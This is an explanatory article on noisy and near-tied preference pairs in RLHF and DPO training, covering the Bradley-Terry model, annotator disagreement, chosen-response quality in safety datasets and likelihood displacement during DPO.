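# Noisy positive responses in preference data: why chosen and rejected answers from capable models are hard to tell apart

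## What is a preference pair, and how does a model learn from it?

Developers usually build a chat assistant by training a neural network to predict text, fine-tuning it on example conversations, and then adjusting it with preference data, which records which of two answers to the same request was judged better. Each preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (the "positive") and one labelled rejected (the "negative"). Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. It is also far easier for people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook.

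Learning from a preference pair depends on the label carrying some information, and sometimes it carries very little. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the phrase "noisy positive responses" for chosen responses "barely distinguishable from negative ones" and proposed D2O, a training method that needs no human-labelled positives. The subject has become more important as models have improved, because two answers from capable models are usually both competent, which makes it harder to choose between them.

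### From a prompt to a training pair

*Lecture 2* of the course that goes with Lambert's book uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence". Suppose a developer sends this prompt to a language model twice, or to two different models. (A model picks its words partly at random, so even the same model will answer differently the second time.) One answer attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other only vaguely mentions light and the atmosphere. An annotator reads both and picks the Rayleigh answer. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response as a preference pair for training.

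*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early version of this pipeline. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the fine-tuning stage and then ranked outputs for a second set of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the ranked outputs came from the fine-tuned model itself. Researchers call such responses on-policy, meaning that they come from the model being trained. The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

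*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent example, a dataset of about 40,000 human-labelled comparisons from Nvidia. The team drew the two responses to each prompt from different models in a pool of 17, and asked three to five annotators to rate each pair on a six-step scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better. The scale has no midpoint, and the guidelines told annotators who considered two responses tied to slightly favour the shorter one. Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid, and the team discarded any pair that even one annotator marked this way. It then averaged the three annotations that agreed most. A pair could still end up tied, because if two annotators slightly favour one response and a third slightly favours the other, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero. The public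 dataset includes these ties, but the team left them out when training its own reward models.

Many developers replace the annotator with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks the responses. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains ratings by GPT-4. Developers usually label the top-rated response to a prompt as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected.

Whoever judges the answers, the strength of the preference is usually discarded before training. Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale, but Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces such ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer. The sky pair, which any reader could label, then has the same format as a pair the annotator hesitated over for a minute.

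### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs a rule that connects them to quality. The standard one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward. The probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

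where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the Rayleigh answer has a reward of 3 and the vague answer a reward of 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so roughly 88 in 100 judgments should favour the Rayleigh answer. If a competent answer with a reward of 2.9 replaces the vague one, the difference shrinks to 0.1, and σ(0.1) is about 0.52. Close to half the judgments will then favour the slightly worse answer, even if no annotator is careless.

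The probability that one answer is preferred over the other depends only on the difference between their rewards, so rewards of 3 and 1 give the same probability as rewards of −7 and −9. A comparison therefore contains no information about whether either answer is good.

The model is a convenient assumption about how people judge. Real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) add in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that people who train on a ready-made dataset often cannot verify whether it fits the model.

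### Reward models and RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model to the pairs. This is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss on a pair, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the observed label. It is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points lower.

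The developer then trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy, π. The expression π(y | x) stands for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. The aim is to maximise

(average of r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy samples. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the language model as it was before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the price of moving. With a large β the policy stays close to the reference, and with a small β it is free to drift a long way in search of reward.

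*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, so a policy that moves too far from such text can get undeserved high scores. Second, the penalty keeps the policy from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues optimised the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm.

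### Direct preference optimization

RLHF involves several models and a delicate reinforcement learning loop. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without either the separate reward model or the loop. The derivation is short. For any given reward, mathematicians already knew which policy maximises the RLHF objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

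The best policy takes the reference probability of each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute, so the formula is of little direct use. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference model:

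−log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

Each term of the form β log( π / π_ref ) is an implicit reward, which measures how much more or less likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. The implicit reward margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward. Training on the loss raises the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

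At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69 on every pair, whether the preference is clear or doubtful. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen response 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected response one-twentieth as likely. The logarithms of those ratios are about 2 and −3, so the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. With β at 0.5, the logarithms would only have to differ by 1 instead of 5 to produce the same margin.

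DPO takes a few lines of code and requires no text generation during training, which explains much of its popularity. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the open models whose developers used DPO, mostly with labels from a strong LLM judge. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one.

### Three faults that share the name of noise

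Both the reward-model loss and the DPO loss depend on the prompt, the two texts and which text the label ranks higher. Neither loss has a term for how sure the annotator was or how good the better answer was. So a pair can be flawed in several ways that look the same in the data, and papers often call all of them noise.

One kind of noise in preference data is a flipped label, where the worse response is marked as chosen. Suppose a student revising for an exam asks a model to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. One response factorises the equation, explains each step and arrives at 2 and 3, while the other just gives 2 and 3. The annotator clicks the wrong button, so the bare answer becomes the chosen response. The explained answer is clearly better, but the chosen one is still correct and usable, so the only error is in the label.

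In a near-tied pair, the quality gap is too small for the labeller to detect reliably. For example, someone might ask for a birthday message to a colleague and get two warm, well-written ones, one of which mentions cake. Neither choice would be a mistake, but the choice provides almost no information. Lambert's textbook gives a real example in which ChatGPT offered him two answers that were very close in content and asked which he preferred.

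The chosen response can also be bad even when the label is right. For example, a user asks how long cooked rice keeps. One response recommends up to two weeks in the fridge, which is far too long, and the other recommends several months on the kitchen counter. The annotator correctly picks the first, which is much better but could still make someone ill. Lambert says that the chosen answer is often only the less incorrect one, and that models can still learn from a well-labelled pair in which both answers are wrong.

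*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) separates incorrect preferences from ambiguous ones, and Im and Li (2025) formally define each in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*. In ε-mislabelled data, every label flips with the same probability ε, regardless of the gap in true reward between the two responses. In ω-uncertain data, the better response is labelled as chosen with probability σ(gap / ω), so errors are more common when the gap is small.

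The two definitions give different error rates. With ε = 0.1 and ω = 1, a pair with a clear gap of 5 is labelled wrongly one time in ten under mislabelling, but less than one time in a hundred under uncertainty. For a gap of 0.1, the error rate is still one in ten under mislabelling, but almost one in two under uncertainty. With ω at 1, the uncertain data are exactly what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Because both losses are based on that model, they already account for some of what people call label noise, though not for random flips of clear pairs. A reward model with enough data can average out the noise that the losses account for.

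Neither definition involves absolute quality, and neither does the scheme in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied. Tied pairs include those whose responses are similarly good or similarly bad, and those with only weak evidence about which response is better. The rice pair would count as clean because its order is correct.

Experimenters can vary the absolute quality of the responses while holding the gap between them steady. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) describes a test with two sets of 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The two responses in each pair have the same score, but one set contains only good responses and the other only bad ones. *AIR* (2025) does the same with pairs whose scores differ, comparing a pair scored 9 and 7 with a pair scored 3 and 1.

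Duan and colleagues use "noisy" for all three faults. Their abstract describes near-ties, but in an appendix they count a positive as noisy if a classifier finds it toxic, which is a matter of absolute quality, or if it is more harmful than the negative, which makes it a flipped label. A pair can have more than one fault. In one pair from their appendix, both responses to a question about sneaking drugs onto a plane suggest hiding places, so the chosen response is bad and the pair is also close to a tie. The faults still need different fixes. A second annotator would probably catch the misclick on the algebra pair, but could not find a real winner between the birthday messages and would confirm the label on the rice.

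## Why do capable models give pairs that are hard to rank, and how common are they?

Many pairs are hard to rank because the two answers are similar. Developers who want a strong assistant usually collect responses from strong models, which tend to answer everyday requests in much the same way. Other pairs are hard to rank even though the answers differ a lot, because people want different things or because the labeller can't tell whether an answer is right.

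### Evenly matched models

Two responses sampled from the same model have an equal chance of being the better one. Responses from two different models get closer to these even odds as the models become more similar in ability. Olmo 3 found that the models generating its responses had become too good to leave much contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and then vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, meaning votes that named a winner. In the median pair, 11.4% of all votes were ties. Among closely matched pairs, where the weaker model won at least 40% of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1%.

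The higher figure is the better guide to preference data from capable models, because only six of the 34 match-ups (17.6%) were close. In the median match-up, the stronger model won about 82% of the decided votes. Lee attributes the wide margins to selection, since match-ups with a clear favourite tended to collect more votes.

Two models can be closely matched overall even when individual pairs of their answers are easy to rank. One model might win every coding question and lose every request for a poem, which would give it a win rate near 50%. Tie votes are better evidence about individual pairs, but visitors still pick a winner in about four votes out of five between closely matched models. Some of those votes reflect real differences in quality, while others probably come from visitors who would have voted the other way on another day. We can't tell which are which from the data, because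 almost every question received only one vote per pair of models.

Collecting more votes on each pair helps less than one might hope. Lee gives a rule of thumb for the number of votes needed to detect a preference nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the gap between one half and the share of people who prefer the more popular option. If 56% of people prefer it, δ is 0.06 and the formula gives about 731 votes. Lee applies the formula to pairs of models, but it also holds for a single pair of responses shown to many people. HelpSteer3 had three to five annotators per pair. With a 56% preference, a single annotator picks the more popular response 56% of the time, a majority of three picks it 59% of the time, and a majority of five picks it 61% of the time.

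### Less room at the top

Answers from capable models are hard to rank because bad answers become rarer as models improve, and many requests limit how good an answer can be. Two correct translations of a sentence, for example, can differ only in wording. Equally good models can still produce very unequal answers if the quality of each model's answers varies widely.

Suppose the rewards of the responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Two random responses then differ by about 1.1 on average, and under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge picks the better one 75% of the time at that gap. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.2, the average gap falls to about 0.23, and the judge picks the better response only 56% of the time.

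It is harder to tell whether real datasets bunch in this way. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that GPT-4 gave the two responses equal or nearly equal ratings in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. Bunching near the top of the scale would produce such ties, but so would pairs of equally poor answers, and Nath and colleagues are partly concerned with pairs in which both responses score low. The rate also depends on how fine the scale is. A judge restricted to whole numbers would give a 9 to both an answer worth 8.6 and one worth 9.4. Because GPT-4 did the scoring, the 17% is only indirect evidence of how often people would see no difference.

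### Differences that people weigh differently

Suppose a patient asks about a scan, and one response is short and reassuring while the other is longer and lists the rare complications. The two are easy to tell apart, but which is better depends on the reader. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

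Answers can be hard to rank even when they can be checked objectively. On BigCodeArena, visitors compare two programs after seeing them run. Lee found that 27 of 66 pairs of models on the site (41%) were closely matched, more than twice the share in Chatbot Arena, and suggests that visitors also care about readability, efficiency and the user interface. The comparison is rough because Lee included BigCodeArena pairs with as few as ten decided votes.

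Agreement between annotators is a more direct measure of how hard pairs are to rank. The contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. The labels are somewhat better than this figure implies, because two annotators can disagree when only one of them has made a mistake. If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability q, they agree with probability

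q² + (1 − q)²

and an agreement rate of 73% corresponds to a q of about 0.84. This assumes that all pairs are equally hard. The same 73% could come from a dataset in which 46% of pairs are so clear that everyone agrees and the other 54% are pure coin flips. A developer would want to treat these two datasets very differently, but the overall agreement rate is identical.

The calculation also assumes that each annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate how harmful requests are from 0 to 100, they found three pairs of requests that meant the same but were worded differently. When one person had rated both versions, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100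 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person in PRISM, a dataset of ratings for chatbot replies, had scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The exchange was "Hello" and a polite greeting in return. They call such responses non-attitudes, a term from survey research for the answers people give to questions on which they have no opinion.

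Three pairs of requests is a small sample, and all of these scores are for single items. Someone whose scores vary from day to day might still choose consistently between two answers shown side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences where one response is clearly better. But they also found that the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

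### Answers the labeller cannot check

Capable models now receive many requests for work such as long proofs and research plans, and comparing two answers to such a request requires expertise and time. A labeller who can't find the flaw in an answer has to judge it by its style or by a general impression.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals, and an automated process kept the best. The comparisons therefore resemble those a developer gets by sampling one capable model repeatedly and discarding the weak answers. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

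Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. It reached 83% when the researcher's scores also differed by at least two points, although fewer than 20 pairs met that condition. So experts could rank some pairs fairly reliably, and they had some idea which ones.

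Baig and colleagues also studied transcripts of the discussions to see why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the science, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one was unaware of relevant earlier work. More careful reading would resolve some of this disagreement, but much of it would remain.

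The team then built a benchmark from 92 pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. To widen the pool, the team also paired proposals written for different prompts. Other researchers' scores matched the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the team couldn't distinguish any other model from chance. The benchmark leaves out the doubtful pairs, so LLM judges would probably do worse on the full set.

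Bias caused part of the trouble. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the prompt, although the researchers had been told not to focus on this. This lowered the models' accuracy most when both proposals answered the same prompt, as the two responses in a preference pair always do. On the 18 pairs of this kind, hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points.

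On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, Fable 5 did better, matching the labels 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the labels reflect the tastes of ten people. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had enough time to form a considered opinion, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little before answering. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark as a test of research judgement, but it matters less for preference data, because a developer with tens of thousands of pairs to label is unlikely to allow more time than that.

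The low scores don't show that models are bad at research in general. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts. The models saw the result of each experiment before planning the next, and their final scores didn't depend on anyone's opinion. A labeller comparing two research proposals doesn't get this kind of feedback.

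### Forced choices

Most labelling schemes require the labeller to pick a winner, even when a pair is hard to rank. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) models a conventional dataset by assuming that the labeller first decides whether either response is better and, if neither is, picks one at random with equal probability. Under this model, if 17% of the pairs in a dataset are ties, then 17% of its labels are random, and the dataset doesn't record which ones.

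If labellers chose at random between responses they couldn't rank, their choices would cancel out over many pairs, but real labellers have consistent biases. HelpSteer3 told its annotators to lean towards the shorter response, while other annotators may lean towards the longer or more confidently worded one. An LLM judge may favour whichever response it reads first. Developers can neutralise this order bias by shuffling the responses, but shuffling doesn't remove a preference for length or confidence, and a model trained on enough such labels can learn that preference.

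*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) calls the smallest quality gap that a labeller can detect the "resolution limit", and reports that many pairs in standard benchmarks fall below it. The limit varies with the labeller. For example, a lawyer may easily rank two legal memos that a crowd worker can't tell apart. The number of near-tied pairs in a dataset therefore depends on who labels them. Some developers let annotators report ties and train on those pairs as ties.

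### Chosen responses in two safety datasets

Duan and colleagues measured how good the chosen responses are in two widely used preference datasets, Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They had two LLM judges compare the chosen responses with the rejected ones, and ran two toxicity detectors on the chosen responses.

| Chosen responses | HH | PKU-SafeRLHF |
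|---|---|---|
| Win rate against rejected, judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.00% | 56.00% |
| Win rate against rejected, judged by GPT-4 | 34.49% | 47.60% |
| Toxic according to the Beaver classifier | 33.88% | 8.03% |
| Toxic according to Perspective | 4.04% | 1.58% |

These numbers come from the paper's appendix. A figure caption in the main text attributes the 54% and 56% to GPT-4, but the appendix lists results for both judges and is probably correct.

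Win rates this close to half could mean that the chosen and rejected responses barely differ, that the judge was weak, or that it valued different things from the original annotators. GPT-4's 34% on HH is too low to be explained by guessing between two options. GPT-4 either often preferred the rejected response or declared many ties, and the published win rate doesn't separate the two.

The measured share of toxic responses depends heavily on the detector. Perspective mainly catches explicit abuse, while Beaver also flags subtler problems, such as advice on non-violent but unethical behaviour. But Beaver is also imprecise, flagging 47% of the responses that PKU-SafeRLHF labels unsafe and 41% of all responses in the dataset.

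The problem looks much larger judging by the dataset's own safety labels than by either detector. According to Duan and colleagues, both responses are unsafe in 47% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, so nearly half of the chosen responses are unsafe. Both are safe in another 16%, and only 37% of pairs have one safe and one unsafe response. For Meta's safety training data for Llama 2, they report that both responses are unsafe in 35% of pairs, both are safe in 47%, and only 18% have one of each. Two unsafe responses can still be ranked when one is far more dangerous than the other, as with the advice on storing rice. But Duan and colleagues worry that a model trained on such pairs will mostly learn differences of style between unsafe answers.

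The responses in both datasets also come from models much weaker than today's, since HH dates from 2022 and PKU-SafeRLHF from 2023. Newer models would presumably produce fewer pairs in which both responses are unsafe and more in which both are safe. That would reduce the number of toxic chosen responses but wouldn't make the pairs easier to rank.

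## What does a near-tied pair do during training?

At the start of training, DPO gives the label on a near-tied pair the same weight as any other label, even though it contains little information. If the two birthday messages have a reward gap of 0.1, an annotator picks the better one 52.5% of the time. The two explanations of the blue sky have a gap of 2, so an annotator picks the better one 88.1% of the time. For a majority vote to be right at least 95% of the time, the sky answers need three independent votes and the birthday messages need about 1,080. (Lee's rule of thumb gives about 4,200 for the birthday messages because it requires a statistically significant majority, not just a correct one.) Most preference datasets have one label per pair, or a handful.

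### The DPO gradient

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. To find that direction, one computes the gradient, written ∇, which lists how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. Write m for the implicit reward margin, so that the DPO loss is −log σ(m). Its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so the only parts of m that depend on the parameters are β log π(y⁺ | x) and −β log π(y⁻ | x). The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss on one pair:

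−β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

A training step moves against this gradient. The first term in the bracket raises the likelihood of the chosen response, and the second lowers the likelihood of the rejected one. The weight σ(−m) is 0.88 when the margin is −2, 0.5 when it is zero, and 0.12 when it is 2. A negative margin means that the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

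The formula does not include the true quality gap. At the start of training the margin is zero on every pair, so the birthday pair and the sky pair each get a weight of 0.5. If the annotator picked the worse birthday message, which happens 47.5% of the time, the weight is still 0.5 and the step goes in the wrong direction.

If a share p of annotators prefer response A to response B, the weight in favour of A, averaged over many labels, is p − σ(m), where m is now A's margin over B. At the start of training, this is 0.025 for the better birthday message and 0.381 for the better sky answer, about fifteen times as much. So a near-tied pair contributes little on average, but any single label on it has the full weight of 0.5.

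The size of a step depends on the bracket as well as the weight, so pairs with equal weights can produce different steps. If the two responses are identical, the terms in the bracket cancel and the pair does not change the model. *DPO-Shift* (2025) lists one such pair, in which both responses are "Female." In another of its examples, the responses differ by little more than the words "the protagonist", so much of the bracket would cancel. But two birthday messages with entirely different wording can produce as large a step as any clear pair.

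### One hard label per pair

If a thousand annotators compared the birthday messages and 525 of them picked the better one, the pushes in the two directions would balance at a margin of 0.1, which is the true reward gap. More generally, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the true preference, log( p / (1 − p) ), which is infinite only when the preference is certain.

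With one label per pair, the recorded share is 100% for the chosen response, so every preference looks certain and nothing pushes the margin back down. At a margin of 0.1, where training on the birthday messages ought to stop, the weight is still 0.475. It falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, but it never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further.

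Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always beats another in the data, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite reward gap to fit, and the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero. Changing the penalty strength β makes no difference, because no finite penalty can balance an infinite reward. This can happen even when people disagree about which response is better. In their example, 80% of people prefer one response, but the dataset contains only a few votes and all of them go the same way. With three votes, that happens about half the time. They proposed a loss called IPO, which sets a finite target for the margin.

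The argument assumes that the model can fit every pair separately. In a real network, all pairs share the same parameters, so labels on similar pairs act somewhat like repeated votes. If a thousand pairs each contain one birthday message that mentions cake and one that doesn't, and the labels are coin flips, the network should learn that mentioning cake makes no difference, provided it doesn't memorise individual pairs. Stopping training early also limits the damage, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge.

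A sizeable share of preference labels may favor the worse response. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the responses in five open DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest that some of the choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical responses. Reward models also make mistakes, so the labels on the remaining 20–30% of pairs are not necessarily wrong.

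### The policy that minimises the DPO loss

Pan and colleagues worked out which policy DPO would reach if training ran to the minimum of the loss. Let p⁺(y | x) be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and p⁻(y | x) the distribution of rejected ones. The optimum is

π(y | x) ∝ ( p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x) )^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The result does not require preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it does assume that the chosen and the rejected response in each pair are independent draws from their distributions.

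With that assumption, the formula takes only a few lines to derive. Take two responses, a and b. The dataset contains the pair with a chosen and b rejected in proportion to p⁺(a) · p⁻(b), and the reverse in proportion to p⁺(b) · p⁻(a). The loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds, so the difference between the implicit rewards of a and b must be

log( p⁺(a) / p⁻(a) ) − log( p⁺(b) / p⁻(b) )

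Each response therefore has an implicit reward of log( p⁺ / p⁻ ), up to a constant. DPO defines the implicit reward as β log( π / π_ref ), so solving for π gives the formula.

If the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the optimal policy is the reference model. This would be the result of training on infinitely many exact ties with coin-flip labels. In a finite dataset, the two distributions differ by chance, and the exponent magnifies the difference. Pan and colleagues report that developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so if a response is 5% more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, its probability rises by 63% relative to that of a response equally common in both (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). At β = 0.03, it becomes about five times as likely.

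An imbalance of 5% can easily arise by chance. Suppose 1,600 near-tied pairs each contain one answer that opens with a greeting and one that doesn't, and annotators choose at random. In about a third of such datasets, they would choose one kind of answer at least 5% more often than the other (820 times to 780, or a wider split).

The same example shows where the independence assumption fails. The formula gives a 2.7-fold increase in the odds of a greeting for the 820–780 split, because greetings are 5% more common among the chosen responses than the rejected ones, and answers without a greeting are 5% more common among the rejected. Both differences come from the same 1,600 votes, so the formula counts the votes twice. Minimising the loss directly on the pairs multiplies the odds by only 1.65. Real datasets are closer to the example than to the assumption, because developers usually sample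 two responses together and then label one chosen and the other rejected. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

### When both responses become less likely

Pan and colleagues' analysis assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately, so a response missing from the data gets no update. In a real network, changing one response's probability also changes others. DPO can therefore widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses while making the chosen response less likely. The loss depends only on how the two responses compare, so it falls as long as the rejected response's probability drops more.

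Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so if both responses lose probability, other responses gain it. Displacement is benign if the gains go to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they go to much worse ones.

The team produced both kinds with a single prompt and one-word answers. They used DPO to train three small models to prefer one word to another. The chosen word's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every setting. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings such as "yes" took its place. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

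This happens because of how a language model picks its next word. The model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and has a similar list for every word it could produce. The more closely a word's list aligns with the hidden embedding, the more likely the model is to pick that word. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts the hidden embedding along the difference between those two words' lists. The words have similar meanings, so their lists have much in common, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share, including much of what makes "No" negative.

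A toy example with two numbers per word shows the effect. Let the first number measure how affirmative a word is and the second how emphatic:

| Word | Affirmative | Emphatic | Change in score per step | Probability before | Probability after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 80% | 28% |
| Never (rejected) | −1.5 | 1 | −1.75 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 10% | 71% |

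The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, −1), so each step makes the hidden embedding more affirmative and less emphatic. "No" goes from 8 times as likely as "Never" to about 340 times as likely, which is what the loss rewards. But "Yes", which was never in the training data, gains the most.

For longer responses, the DPO gradient gives a simple condition. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. After a small step on one pair, the log-likelihood of the chosen response changes in proportion to

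‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

where ‖g⁺‖ is the length of g⁺, and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. The first term is the direct push on the chosen response. The second is a side effect of pushing the rejected response down, which *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) calls a "coupling drag". The chosen response loses probability when the drag is larger than the push. That requires the gradients to point in similar directions and g⁻ to be the longer of the two.

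Razin and colleagues derived a similar measure that takes less compute, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To calculate it, they sum the hidden embeddings along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one.

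In an experiment on safety training, the team had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each answer a set of unsafe requests twice, and labelled refusals as better than compliant answers. Both models already refused most of the requests, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more often, but refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama.

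Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so a biased tie-breaker did not cause the fall in refusal rates. The rates also fell when the team trained only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two compliant answers. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the refusal rates fall again.

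This is strong evidence that near-tied pairs can do damage, but it comes from small models and a narrow task in which most pairs had the same fault. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. The CHES score also measures how similar two answers are, so it would miss many near-ties between dissimilar answers, such as a funny birthday message and a touching one that may be equally good. Similar answers can also be easy to rank, as when two proofs differ in one decisive line.

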